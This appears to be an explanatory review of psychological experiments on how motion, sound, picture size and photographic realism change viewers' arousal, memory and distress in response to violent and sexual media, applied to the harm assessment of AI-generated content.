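# How motion, sound and realism affect the harm done by generated violent and sexual media

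## What is being compared, and why form might matter

AI systems can now generate violent and sexual material as text, audio, still images, silent video and video with sound. These forms, usually called modalities, are the ones compared here. The companies that build these systems have to judge how much harm such material could do. They also pay people to try to make the systems produce it, a practice called red-teaming, so that engineers can find and fix the failures. Both jobs raise the question of whether a scene does more harm as a video than as a photograph or a page of text, and if so by how much.

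Suppose someone asks a generator for a scene in which a man attacks his neighbour with a hammer on the stairs of a block of flats. Readers of the text version have to imagine the scene, and can leave it vague. The audio version has the blows, the neighbour's voice and the echo of the stairwell, but no picture. A still image shows one instant, perhaps the raised hammer or the body afterwards. A silent clip shows the attack unfold, and a clip with sound also includes the neighbour's voice.

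Ranking these from mildest to worst is not enough, because several things change at once between the paragraph and the clip, and modality is only the most obvious. Motion can vary while everything else stays the same, as when someone pauses the clip. Photographic realism, meaning how closely a picture looks like a camera recording, is separate from motion. A photograph of the attack has more of it than an animated cartoon does, even though only the cartoon moves. Believed reality is whether the viewer thinks the event or the person is real, whatever the picture looks like. A courtroom artist's drawing of an actual killing has no photographic realism, yet the viewer takes the killing as fact. A flawless generated clip labelled as artificial looks just like a recording, but the viewer does not take its events as real.

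Stills and clips also differ in duration. A viewer can glance at the still for half a second, but the clip has a set length. If an experimenter shows stills for six seconds and clips for a minute, and viewers find the clips more upsetting, the cause could be the motion or the extra 54 seconds. A matched-content comparison is meant to solve this by presenting the same scene in two forms, so that only the form differs. The match can still be incomplete, since the hammer clip contains the fall down the stairs and the still does not.

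### What generators produce in each form

Language models can write a scene at any length, and image generators make stills that pass for photographs. Video has changed most recently. By November 2026, video models were expected to have built-in sound, and standard clips ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). At least one of the three best-rated video models had open weights, so anyone can download it and run it without the filters on a company's own service.

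Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, announced that month, is a fair example of an ordinary commercial product. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it makes clips of three to 15 seconds, while its predecessor's limit was ten. Google promises natural-sounding dialogue that matches the speakers' lips, and characters who look the same from shot to shot, so a user can extend a clip into a longer sequence. The company's own announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), says the price is also 30% lower.

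*Eleven v4* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes a speech generator from ElevenLabs that varies tone, pacing and emotion to suit the context and can copy a particular person's voice. About 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests.

The films that psychologists use to study trauma tend to be much longer than generated clips. *Investigation of the impact of total sleep deprivation at home*, for example, used a 15-minute compilation of eleven distressing clips. A single generated clip is a small fraction of that footage, although a person who tests generators for a living may see a great many in a day.

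### Who can be harmed, and how researchers measure it

Generated violent and sexual media may harm both the people who ask for it and the people who come across it. It may also harm those who see it as part of their job, namely red-teamers and the content moderators who review material on a platform and decide whether it breaks the rules. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that moderators have reported anger, anxiety and intrusive thoughts, and that Meta paid $52 million to settle with moderators who developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at work.

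The people depicted can be harmed without watching the media themselves. A woman whose face someone has put into a sexual video may never watch it. The harm to her comes from what other people see, believe and pass on, so bodily reactions to the screen are the wrong thing to measure. Form could still matter to her, for instance if a moving face and a cloned voice convince more people that the video is real.

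The quickest measures for viewers and workers are ratings of valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person feels, from calm to agitated. *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation* (Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues, 2008) used 96 photographs already rated for both on nine-point scales. The unpleasant pictures averaged 2.4 for valence and 5.9 for arousal, the pleasant ones 7.0 and 5.5, and the neutral ones 4.9 and 3.4. The pleasant and unpleasant sets were therefore far apart in valence but about equally arousing.

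Twenty-seven students looked at each picture for six seconds while sensors on the palm recorded skin conductance, a measure of sweating used as a sign of arousal. The researchers took the largest change between one and four seconds after the picture appeared. Highly arousing pictures raised skin conductance by the same amount whether they were pleasant or unpleasant, so skin conductance alone can't be used to distinguish horror from delight. Heart rate did differ, slowing by 1.76 beats a minute for unpleasant pictures and 0.87 for pleasant ones.

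The difference between arousal and harm matters especially for violent and sexual material. *Emotion and motivation I* (Bradley, Codispoti and colleagues, 2001), an earlier picture study, found the largest skin conductance responses and the strongest reports of arousal for pictures of threat, violent death and erotica. A brief rise in arousal is a normal response, not an injury. Erotica produces it about as reliably as pictures of corpses do, and people pay to be frightened in cinemas and leave unharmed. An experiment showing that video raises arousal more than stills therefore does not by itself show that video does more harm.

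Arousal is also relevant. McDonough and colleagues cite evidence that people who find a task more emotional later have more intrusions, which are unwanted memories that come to mind by themselves. Arousal is probably best treated as a possible step towards harm.

Mood questionnaires track responses over minutes rather than the seconds covered by skin conductance. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) has ten positive words, such as "excited", and ten negative ones, such as "scared". People rate how strongly they feel each at that moment from 1 to 5, giving separate positive and negative scores between 10 and 50. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI) has a short form with six statements about present feelings, each rated from 1 to 4, for a total between 6 and 24. Researchers usually give both questionnaires before and after the material and compare the scores.

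Counting intrusions comes closer to what most people mean by lasting harm. McDonough and colleagues had people view graphic images, then read an unrelated article for five minutes and press a key whenever one of the images came back to them. They also asked how distressing, vivid and intense the memories were, since several faint memories may trouble a person less than a single distressing one. In the trauma film paradigm, volunteers watch distressing film and log their intrusions, usually for a week. A form of media that raises the five-minute count may not raise the week-long count.

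PTSD is the most severe of these harms. A diagnosis under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires a qualifying exposure to trauma followed by four kinds of symptoms: intrusion, avoidance of reminders, worsened mood and beliefs, and changes in reactivity such as poor sleep or being constantly on guard. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment. No laboratory experiment with healthy volunteers is designed to cause PTSD, so evidence on how form affects it has to come from surveys of people who have seen such material elsewhere.

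### The DSM-5 rule on media exposure

Watching something terrible on a screen does not usually count as a trauma under the manual. One of the four kinds of exposure that qualify is repeated or extreme contact with the details of traumatic events, such as when police officers repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. A note excludes exposure through "electronic media, television, movies, or pictures, unless this exposure is work related", as reproduced in the Center for Substance Abuse Treatment's *Trauma-Informed Care in Behavioral Health Services* (2014). A teenager who watches a beheading at home therefore cannot meet the criterion, though a moderator who watches the same file at work can.

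The restriction is partly a response to how cases were counted. The previous edition did not specify whether media reports qualified as exposure. According to *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5* (Pai, Suris and North, 2017), researchers then counted television coverage of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made nearly everyone in the United States a potential case. One estimate of "probable PTSD" came to 4% of the population, or 11 million people. Pai and colleagues regard such figures as an artefact of a loose definition.

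Critics answer that symptoms also occur outside the workplace. *Why the COVID-19 pandemic is a traumatic stressor* cites research on the Boston Marathon bombing in which media exposure was associated with higher acute stress than being there. After the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* found a higher risk of PTSD among indirectly exposed people who had viewed more gory videos in the first week. These are associations, and frightened people may well seek out more footage. Viewers also knew the events were real, so the findings apply to generated material only to the extent that believing the footage is real makes no difference.

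The rule depends on whether exposure is part of a person's job, and it lists television, films and pictures together, so it doesn't support treating video as worse than stills. The manual also refers to "actual or threatened" death, injury or sexual violence. On a literal reading, a red-teamer who spends months looking at invented killings may have no qualifying event, because nobody died. The criteria date from 2013, well before this question could arise. A person can be unwell without meeting them, so the rule is better read as a limit on one diagnosis than as evidence that some media are harmless.

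### What the main theories predict

The psychologists Peter Lang and Margaret Bradley treat emotion as preparation for action. In *Emotion and the motivational brain* (2010), they describe brain circuits that evolved early to keep animals alive. These circuits sharpen the senses and ready the body when a danger or an opportunity appears. *Emotions in motion* summarises the theory as two systems, an appetitive one that promotes approach and a defensive one that primes avoidance.

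If this is right, form should matter to the extent that it supplies cues that something is happening nearby, such as a man moving towards the camera or a scream. Video with sound should therefore produce more arousal than a still image, in both violent and sexual scenes.

The size of the gain is less clear, because still images already trigger the system. Cuthbert, Schupp and colleagues (2000), in *Brain potentials in affective picture processing*, recorded a change in brain activity that began 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared and lasted for most of its six seconds on screen. The change was larger for pictures that people found more arousing, such as erotic or violent ones. Participants presumably knew they were looking at a picture on a monitor and still reacted. So the theory gives some reason to expect that telling viewers a clip is artificial will do little to reduce their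 initial reaction, but it is much less useful for predicting effects over the following week.

Chris Brewin, and separately Anke Ehlers and David Clark, developed theories that intrusive memories are poorly integrated sensory memories. On these theories, the mind stores the sights and sounds of an overwhelming event in detail but does not tie them properly to a time, a place and a sequence. Later, a chance reminder, such as a hammer in a shop window, brings a fragment back with no sense that it belongs to the past. If so, media with richer sensory detail should leave more intrusive memories, and sound should leave intrusive memories of its own.

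However, motion could either increase or reduce the harm. A clip adds detail, but it also shows the order of events, which might help a viewer put the memory in context. A single image of the body on the stairs, with no before or after, could be harder to put in context.

Habituation is the tendency of a response to shrink as the same stimulus repeats. It predicts a weaker response to the tenth second of an unchanging image than to the first, and to the hundredth hammer attack seen in a week than to the first. A moving clip keeps changing, so the response to it should fade more slowly than the response to a still shown for the same time. For workers, the DSM-5 criterion suggests that repetition can instead add to the harm, since it is part of what makes their exposure count. Both could be true if the bodily reaction fades while memories accumulate, so a moderator who seems calm may still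 have been harmed.

Finally, psychological distance is how near or far something feels from oneself, here and now. The idea comes from construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things. Something can be distant in four ways: in time, in space, socially, or by being unlikely or hypothetical. The last is similar to believed reality. If distance dampens emotion, a viewer who knows that the man on the stairs never existed should feel less, and one watching a clip that looks and sounds like a neighbour's phone recording should feel more, because the scene seems nearer.

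There is decent evidence that distance dampens emotion in general. Moran and Eyal (2022), in *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction*, combined 230 effects (from 100 studies, by McDonough and colleagues' count) and found that a distant perspective reduced emotional experience by g = 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.63), or about half a standard deviation. The effect was larger for basic emotions (0.64), such as fear, than for self-conscious ones (0.29), such as shame. Distance may therefore do less to reduce the shame that sexual material can cause.

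Moran and Eyal tested the perspective a person takes, often on a personal memory or an imagined scenario. They did not test modality, so the 0.52 does not estimate the difference between a clip and a still, or between a clip labelled as generated and the same clip without the label. They measured felt emotion, so effects on intrusions and PTSD symptoms remain an open question.

Recent evidence has also weakened the theory behind this idea. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested whether distance makes thinking more abstract in four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The effect of distance in time was d = 0.08 (d is again a difference in standard deviations), compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effect of hypothetical distance, the kind closest to whether people believe something is real,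 was 0.03. Calderon and colleagues did not measure emotion, so the dampening effect may still be real but have another explanation. However, they cite a reanalysis of the older abstraction studies that found signs of bias and a corrected effect near zero, so the emotional effect may be somewhat inflated too.

Davis and colleagues (2011) found that people responded differently to pictures of negative scenes when asked to imagine the scenes moving closer or farther away. But the participants reported that they had to imagine the movement explicitly for it to work. This suggests that viewers who read "AI-generated" in the corner of the screen and do nothing further with the information may not get much distance from what they see.

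## Experiments comparing still pictures, moving pictures and sound

Psychologists have compared moving and still versions of the same scenes since at least the 1990s. In *Roll 'em!*, Detenber, Simons and Bennett (1998) showed people both versions of 27 scenes from films and television programmes. The viewers rated how they felt, and the researchers recorded skin conductance and heart rate to see whether these physical responses matched the ratings.

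People rated moving scenes as more arousing than stills and had larger skin conductance responses to them, particularly when the scene was already arousing. Violent and sexual scenes are highly arousing, so they are probably among the scenes where motion increases arousal most. Heart rate also tended to slow more during moving scenes, which the researchers attributed to closer attention.

The results for valence were less clear. Motion led viewers to rate pleasant scenes as more pleasant and unpleasant scenes as more unpleasant, but the bodily measures showed no such shift. In *Emotion processing in three systems*, Simons, Detenber and colleagues (1999) showed moving and still pictures to 35 people and recorded their facial muscle activity, since frowning and smiling are bodily signs of valence. Motion had what they called a "dramatic" effect on arousal but hardly changed valence. Moving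 pictures also held people's attention for longer.

In both experiments, each person saw both stills and clips. This is efficient because everyone serves as their own comparison, but a still may seem flat to someone who has just watched a clip. *Image motion and context* (Simons, Detenber and colleagues, 2000) therefore compared separate groups and found a nearly identical pattern, so someone who sees only the clip should feel the extra arousal too.

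Motion raises arousal but leaves valence more or less unchanged, plausibly because valence depends mostly on what is happening in the scene, and motion doesn't change that. A man hitting his neighbour with a hammer is horrible in both a photograph and a clip. But the clip looks more like something happening right now, and in Lang and Bradley's theory that sort of cue readies the body for action. This makes harm harder to judge, because people who watch the clip are more aroused but don't find it much more unpleasant.

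### Recent comparisons using clips with sound

Farkas, Gehr and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Realistic Emotional Perception With EEG*, used material closer to what a generator produces today. They collected 90 ten-second videos, shot from a single viewpoint at about eye level, with natural sound and no music or professional lighting. For 85 of them, the matching still was a frame from the video. For the other five, no frame made sense alone, so the team found a similar photograph elsewhere.

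Forty-five students watched both the videos and the stills while researchers recorded their brain activity, and then rated them on nine-point scales. Unpleasant videos averaged 6.81 for arousal and unpleasant stills 6.63. The gap was wider for pleasant material, at 5.98 for videos and 5.54 for stills. For neutral scenes, such as shopping in a market, arousal did not differ reliably between the two formats. Valence ratings hardly differed between videos and stills. Unpleasant videos and unpleasant stills both averaged 3.31, well above the bottom of the scale, so the similarity is probably not due to a lack of room for lower ratings.

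The pattern only partly agrees with Detenber and colleagues' finding that motion adds most to scenes that are already arousing. Motion added nothing to neutral scenes, as expected, but it added less to unpleasant scenes than to pleasant ones, even though the unpleasant scenes were the most arousing. An unpleasant photograph may already produce most of the arousal that a video would. The choice of material may also explain the result, because the team could not ethically gather videos of mutilation and instead used footage of surgery, which is gory but doesn't show anyone being attacked.

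Gehr's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Emotion-Modulated Electrophysiological Reactivity*, describes the same experiment with slightly different exclusions, so the two reports should count as one piece of evidence. To save time in a session of about two hours, participants could rate each video after glancing at its thumbnail, without watching it again. A thumbnail is very like a still, so this could have shrunk the difference between the ratings of videos and stills. On the other hand, the videos lasted ten seconds in the main session and the stills two, and the longer exposure might have exaggerated the difference.

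An Italian experiment avoided both problems. Romeo, Fusina and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Slides and Video Clips as Different Methods for Inducing Emotions*, showed 40 young adults 45 frightening, erotic or neutral clips from films and documentaries, and a screenshot from each. Each clip or screenshot lasted 13 seconds, and people rated it as soon as it ended. Frightening and erotic clips were more arousing than the matching screenshots, but neutral clips were not. Valence ratings for the frightening and erotic scenes were about the same in both forms.

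Showing a photograph and a clip for thirteen seconds each isn't a perfectly fair comparison, though, because a viewer may have taken in everything in the photograph after three or four. Online, people usually scroll past a still when they've had enough of it.

### When photographs were more arousing than film

*Emotion Elicitation* (Uhrig, Trautmann and colleagues, 2016) reports a result that seems to contradict all of this. The researchers recruited 144 students and analysed the ratings of 139. In groups of about 35, the students sat in a lecture room and watched three kinds of material on a big screen: single photographs shown for six seconds, sets of three photographs shown for two seconds each, and six-second film clips. The researchers expected the clips to elicit emotion at least as well as the photographs.

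The negative clips left people feeling less bad than the negative photographs did. On a nine-point scale where lower is unhappier, people started the session at an average of 6.3 and averaged 3.8 after negative clips and 3.0 after single negative photographs, a large difference between the two formats (d = 0.89). The arousal results were more mixed. The team had split its material into two sets and shown each to about half the students. In one set, negative clips were less arousing than single negative photographs (d = 0.52). In the other, the two did not differ reliably, though the runs of three photographs were more arousing than the clips in both sets. Positive clips were no less arousing than positive photographs, and in one set they were more arousing (d = 0.53).

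Both sets of findings can be right because the studies compared different things. Detenber, Simons and their colleagues compared moving and still versions of the same scene. Uhrig and colleagues compared clips from Hollywood films with photographs of different subjects. Most of the single photographs came from the International Affective Picture System, a standard library that psychologists have tested on many viewers. The negative clips included a man standing among graves in *Saving Private Ryan* and the sad face of a basketball player in *Coach Carter*. A photograph of a badly injured person may upset people more than a clip of a disappointed athlete because of what it shows, so that difference would not be evidence about the effect of motion.

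Uhrig and colleagues suggest three further reasons. Six seconds may be too short for a film scene to build, since clips in the other film studies they cite averaged roughly two to three and a half minutes. The photographs showed real people suffering, while the films were fictional. Many students had also seen the films before. The last two explanations fit poorly with the results for the positive clips, which were just as fictional and familiar but had about as strong an effect as the positive photographs.

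The clips give some support to the explanation based on length. The negative clips that worked best showed a complete action. In one that the researchers cite, from *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre*, a man strikes another man's head with a hammer. They point out that photographs usually show the result of an action that is already over. An extract from a feature film often shows neither the act nor its result. Generated video need not have this weakness, because a user can ask for six seconds showing only the blow.

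The mixed results in the wider literature probably have a similar cause. Gehr describes three reviews of methods for producing emotion in the laboratory. One concluded that pictures generally worked better, one found videos better, and one found the two equally effective except for sadness, where films did better. Such reviews pool experiments that used different scenes, so they can't isolate the effect of form. Together with Uhrig and colleagues' results, they do show that a disturbing photograph can easily be worse to look at than a mild video.

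### Computer-generated animals

All the material so far came from cameras. *Better than the real thing* (Schell, 2010) reports an experiment by Schell, Courtney and other colleagues that also used computer-generated images. They wanted to know whether artificial spiders and snakes could replace real ones in exposure therapy, where patients face the thing they fear, increasingly in virtual reality. Eighteen people with a strong fear of spiders or snakes and 20 with little fear saw ordinary photographs, computer-generated stills and computer-generated videos.

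The videos produced more arousal than either kind of still, as measured by people's own ratings and by skin conductance. They also had a larger effect on the startle reflex, the blink people make at a sudden noise. People blink harder when looking at something unpleasant, so researchers use the blink as a sign that the brain has switched into a defensive state. The computer-generated stills and the photographs did not differ in their effects. Fearful people also had larger skin conductance responses and a faster heartbeat for the animal they feared than for the other unpleasant animal, especially when the feared animal was computer-generated and moving.

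This experiment is the closest of these to generated media. People reacted strongly to animals that existed only as computer graphics, even with the graphics of 2010. Motion seems to have mattered more than whether the picture came from a camera. But with only 38 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference between photographs and computer-generated stills, so it doesn't show that the two are equivalent. People with an animal phobia also react to the animal almost automatically, so the result may not carry over to a generated scene of one person hurting another, where the viewer might care a good deal about whether the victim is real.

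In the experiments with film and television scenes, heart rate slowed, as it does when people pay attention to something, but in the fearful viewers it rose. So a clip can hold one person's attention and put a more fearful person into a state closer to alarm. An average across viewers would hide this difference, which matters when the viewers include people who have been through an assault.

### Brain responses

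Brain recordings haven't yet settled which form has more effect, even though they don't depend on how people use a rating scale.

Brain responses to video are harder to measure than responses to still pictures, mostly for technical reasons. For still pictures, researchers use the late positive potential, a slow brain response that Cuthbert and colleagues found to be larger for more arousing pictures. Farkas and colleagues measured it between 400 and 900 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Researchers detect this response by averaging many trials, aligned to the moment the picture appears. A video has no single moment to align to because something new keeps happening.

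Farkas and colleagues tried to get round this with a border that flickered around the video 7.5 times a second. The flicker drives a matching rhythm in the visual parts of the brain, and they expected this rhythm to weaken when an emotional video drew attention away from the border. Activity near that frequency did fall during emotional videos, but peer review revealed that the fall was part of a general drop between 3 and 10 cycles a second and was not specific to the flicker.

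The difference between emotional and neutral videos on this measure was about as large as the difference between emotional and neutral stills on the late positive potential. This suggests that stills are not a weak substitute for video, but it doesn't show that the two affect the brain equally, because the team used a different measure for each and had to rescale both to compare them. Stills of erotica and gore also raised the late positive potential more than people's arousal ratings would predict, while the video measure tracked the ratings more closely. There were only eight erotic and five surgical scenes, so this finding is tentative and needs follow-up.

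Romeo and colleagues measured alpha waves, a brain rhythm that weakens when an area becomes more active, for both stills and clips. Emotional stills activated a visual area on the left side of the brain more than neutral stills did, while emotional clips activated the matching area on the right. This is evidence that the brain handles the two forms somewhat differently, but it doesn't show that either has a stronger effect. The team based its claim that clips have the stronger emotional effect on the arousal ratings. Alpha activity had no systematic relationship with those ratings, and the team didn't record skin conductance or heart rate.

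### Memory for moving and still scenes

If moving scenes are also easier to remember, motion could affect viewers long after the arousal has faded. Several experiments have found that people recognise film clips better than stills from the same clips, which psychologists call the dynamic superiority effect. The effect appears even when the memory test uses stills. This may be because motion draws attention and a clip contains more information than a still.

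Those experiments used neutral scenes, however. Cox, Foret-Bruno and colleagues (2025) found only one earlier study that tested memory for both moving and still emotional scenes, by Subramanian and colleagues in 2014, and its result was the opposite. People remembered fewer details about a target object from extracts of Hollywood-style films than from stills. The difference was absent for neutral scenes and only marginal for positive ones, so negative scenes probably accounted for most of it. This may be because a viewer watching a frightening scene unfold has less time to study the objects in it than a viewer looking at a photograph.

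Cox and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own with 60 pictures of single negative, positive or neutral objects. The moving versions were simple PowerPoint animations in which the object flew in from a corner and grew as it approached. In the first experiment, 140 students saw each object for three seconds and later listed all they could remember. They recalled an average of 8.2 negative objects, 7.3 positive ones and 6.7 neutral ones. Motion made no reliable difference. Emotion, but not motion, also helped memory in a smaller laboratory experiment and in a third experiment that tested recognition.

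An object sliding across a slide is very different from a filmed assault, and the objects were only mildly arousing, with none scoring above 4.6 out of 7. The experiments also tested whether people could remember the objects when asked, which is different from having intrusive memories. Still, they show that movement alone isn't enough to make something memorable. If violent clips stay with people longer than violent photographs, the cause is more likely to be the events in the clip than the movement itself.

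### Sexual material

Uhrig and colleagues looked for earlier studies that directly compared pictures and films and found only two, one by Heiman and one by Julien and Over, both about sexual arousal. Films were more effective than pictures in both. Romeo and colleagues' erotic clips likewise received higher ratings of general arousal than screenshots of the same scenes.

These results need careful interpretation because sexual arousal is a specific response that people often seek out, whereas the other experiments measured general arousal. A stronger sexual response could still cause harm if it leads people to watch more or look for more extreme material, but an hour-long experiment can't show that.

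The choice of participants and scenes also limits the results. Romeo and colleagues' erotic scenes showed only heterosexual couples, so they recruited only heterosexual viewers, and the scenes served as the pleasant condition. Coming across a generated rape scene by accident is very different, and the frightening clips may be a better guide to its effects than the erotic ones. Many of the frightening clips showed a man and a woman together, and the intended victim was almost always the woman. The researchers thought this might have led female viewers to identify with her. Viewers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire also rated the frightening clips as more unpleasant (r = −0.38).

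The stronger effect of film over still pictures doesn't show where spoken and written sexual material would rank, because readers and listeners imagine the scenes themselves and can make them milder or more personal than anything on a screen. The brain-recording studies by Farkas and colleagues and Romeo and colleagues don't show this either, because neither included a written or audio-only version of any scene.

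### Sound alone and sound added to pictures

Sound can produce an emotional response by itself. Gehr found two studies that recorded the late positive potential while people listened to sounds such as music and nature. In both, emotional sounds affected it much as emotional pictures do, though in one the effect came later, between 1 and 1.8 seconds after the sound began. Two more studies found that emotional words and syllables produced a stronger early brain response than neutral speech. So the audio version of the hammer attack would presumably have an effect without any picture. However, none of these studies compared sound with a picture or clip of the same event, and music and single syllables are very different from the sound of someone begging for their life.

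The effect of adding sound to pictures is harder to isolate, because researchers have usually changed sound and motion together. Farkas and colleagues' videos had natural sound and their stills were silent. Romeo and colleagues kept the original audio for their emotional clips, gave the neutral clips only a musical score, and showed all the screenshots in silence. Uhrig and colleagues' clips kept the films' dialogue, effects and orchestral music. In each study, the effect that people tend to credit to motion may partly come from the sound.

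Sound may add considerably to a clip's emotional effect. Romeo and colleagues repeat a film directors' rule of thumb, which they did not test, that a thriller scene loses most of its impact without audio. Gehr cites experiments in which sound that clashed with the picture, such as calm music over an action scene, weakened people's emotional responses. If that holds for generated video, a clip with badly matched sound might affect people less than a silent one, and improvements in generated speech and lip movements would be making clips more upsetting even if the picture were otherwise unchanged. But this is a guess based on a handful of results about music.

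A simple experiment could separate the effect of sound from the effect of motion and show whether their combined effect is greater than the sum of the two. Researchers would compare four versions of each scene: a silent still, a still with the sound of the event, a silent clip and a clip with sound. None of the experiments described here did this, so risk assessors who give silent video and video with sound different weights are relying on intuition for the difference.

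### Picture size

Picture size is a useful comparison for motion because it can also be changed without changing the content. In 1996, Detenber and Reeves found that people rated large pictures as more arousing than small ones but no different in valence, the same pattern as for motion. They suggested that a large picture encourages people to respond as if it were real.

In *The Effect of Content and Physical Properties of Affective Pictures* (2006), Sánchez-Navarro and Martínez-Selva showed 54 photographs to 61 students, half of them on a projector screen 120 centimetres wide and the other half on a television 52 centimetres wide. Everyone sat two metres away. Picture size had no reliable effect on the startle blink, skin conductance, heart rate, viewing time or ratings, while content affected all of them. In the skin conductance data, the effect of content was about 16 times as large as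 the effect of size.

Size may still matter despite this result. Students who saw the large unpleasant pictures rated them at 6.34 for arousal, against 5.88 for the small ones, and the large pictures were also rated more arousing for pleasant and neutral scenes. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a difference of half a point. The gap between unpleasant videos and stills in Farkas and colleagues' data was less than half as large, so a design like this could also have missed a motion effect of that size.

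De Cesarei and Codispoti (2010), in *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement*, had 40 people each view pictures at several sizes, which makes small differences easier to detect. The pictures included erotic couples, threats and mutilated bodies. At full size, a picture took up about 21 degrees of the viewer's field of vision. The researchers also showed pictures at a third of that width, roughly the width of an upright phone at arm's length, and at an eighth. They blurred others without shrinking them, to find out whether small pictures have less effect because they seem farther away or because they lose detail.

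Average arousal for the pictures of mutilated bodies fell from 6.23 at full size to 5.74 at a third of the width and 4.93 at an eighth. For the erotic pictures it fell from 5.28 to 4.95 and then 4.38. Shrinking the pictures also reduced the extra skin conductance that emotional pictures normally produce. Blurring had similar but weaker effects, so lost detail can't fully explain the effects of shrinking, and apparent distance probably plays a part.

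Shrinking or blurring the pictures did not change their effect on the startle blink. People still blinked harder at a noise while looking at threats and mutilation than while looking at neutral pictures. The researchers concluded that a picture engages the brain's defensive system as long as people can make out what it shows. The body just prepares less for action when the picture is small or unclear. Someone who reports feeling calmer with a small picture probably does feel calmer, but the picture may still affect them.

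### How large the motion effect is

The experiments with matched scenes agree on the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how it is expressed. Farkas and colleagues report d = 0.83 for pleasant scenes and 0.47 for unpleasant ones, and Romeo and colleagues' statistics give about 0.68 across all their scenes. Each person rated both forms, so this kind of d measures how consistently people rated the video higher. A medium or large value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two ratings were far apart. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.47 means that about two people in three rated the unpleasant videos as more arousing than the stills.

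The gap was 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. Measured against the spread of ratings between people, as most effect sizes are, it was roughly 0.2 for unpleasant scenes and 0.5 for pleasant ones. The figure is also a little uncertain, since Gehr's analysis of the same experiment, which included three more people, gave a gap of 0.24 points for unpleasant scenes.

As a yardstick, the table compares the effects of other changes on the nine-point arousal scale. The experiments used different scenes and different people, so only the rough order of size is meaningful.

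| Change | Rise in average arousal rating | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral still to unpleasant still | 2.48 | Farkas and colleagues |
| Picture of mutilation, an eighth of full width to full width | 1.30 | De Cesarei and Codispoti |
| Unpleasant picture, television to projector | 0.46 (not reliable) | Sánchez-Navarro and Martínez-Selva |
| Pleasant still to pleasant video with sound | 0.44 | Farkas and colleagues |
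| Picture of mutilation, heavily blurred to sharp | 0.41 | De Cesarei and Codispoti |
| Unpleasant still to unpleasant video with sound | 0.18 | Farkas and colleagues |

A scene's content matters far more than whether it moves. Going from a neutral still to an unpleasant one raised arousal about 14 times as much as going from the unpleasant still to the video. Gehr similarly reports that, by a standard measure, the kind of scene accounted for 57% of the variation in ratings and the form for about 2%.

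The true effect for violent generated video could be larger, because some participants rated videos from thumbnails, footage of surgery is milder than footage of murder, and ten seconds may be too short for a clip to have its full effect. The effect of motion alone could be smaller, because the videos also had sound. For short clips, the matched experiments support a modest rise in arousal, between a fifth and a half of a point on a nine-point scale, and almost no change in how unpleasant the scene feels. An assessor would need evidence beyond these ratings to count a violent video as twice as harmful as a still from it.

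## Experiments on realism and on believing that an image is artificial

The experiment with computer-generated spiders and snakes suggested that a picture can frighten someone even if it didn't come from a camera. But those graphics were easier to tell from photographs than today's generated images are, so they probably looked artificial to the viewers, who probably also believed they were artificial.

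Other experiments test appearance and belief separately. To study photographic realism, researchers compare generated pictures with photographs. To study the effect of believing a picture is real, they usually show people real photographs and tell them that some are artificial, which changes the belief without changing the picture.

### Generated pictures and photographs

Psychologists have begun to generate pictures for their experiments, so they have had to check whether those pictures evoke the intended states. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) produced 847 images meant to evoke twelve states, including fear, disgust, anger and sadness. They tested the images with 2,470 people across six studies. In the first study, people also rated 96 pictures from existing research libraries, using scales from 1 to 7.

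The generated images produced the intended emotion about as strongly as the existing pictures (averaging 4.75 against 4.67) and were very slightly more arousing (2.29 against 2.17). The generated negative images produced slightly weaker negative feelings than the existing ones (5.18 against 5.35), with a little less anger, disgust and sadness, but not less fear. In the main statistical model, which allowed for differences between individual pictures, only the difference in arousal was reliable.

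Behnke and colleagues think safety filters are a likely reason for the weaker negative images. They had trouble generating visible injuries and acts of violence, and early in the project the filters blocked even street fights. Midjourney and Google's Imagen were stricter than some other models, such as Seedream, which produced highly realistic disgusting scenes. Less restrictive open models later made moderately negative scenes possible too. The library therefore lacks the material that red-teamers try to get, and its results may understate how strongly images from an unfiltered generator can affect a viewer.

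The same project also estimated how large such gaps must be for people to notice them. Participants compared pairs of pictures directly. When they called one picture "a little" stronger, the two pictures' ratings typically differed by 0.32 points for negative feeling and 0.22 for arousal. The average gaps between generated and existing pictures were therefore too small for most people to notice. If these thresholds apply to other experiments, so was the gap in arousal that Farkas and colleagues found between unpleasant videos and stills.

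The generated images were not copies of the existing pictures, so differences in content could have hidden or created a difference in effect. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), at the University of Florida, avoided this problem in *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images* by generating a counterpart for each photograph. They used 60 photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a third of them unpleasant, and showed each photograph and counterpart for three seconds to people in a brain scanner.

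In a preliminary analysis of 28 people, photographs and generated images both activated higher visual areas and the insula, a region involved in emotion. The researchers then trained software to identify from brain activity whether someone was looking at a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photograph. The software could do the same for generated images, and software trained on generated images also worked for photographs. So the brain seems to sort the two kinds of image in much the same way. The test is less informative about the strength of the response, because the software could also succeed if one kind of image produced a weaker response with the same pattern.

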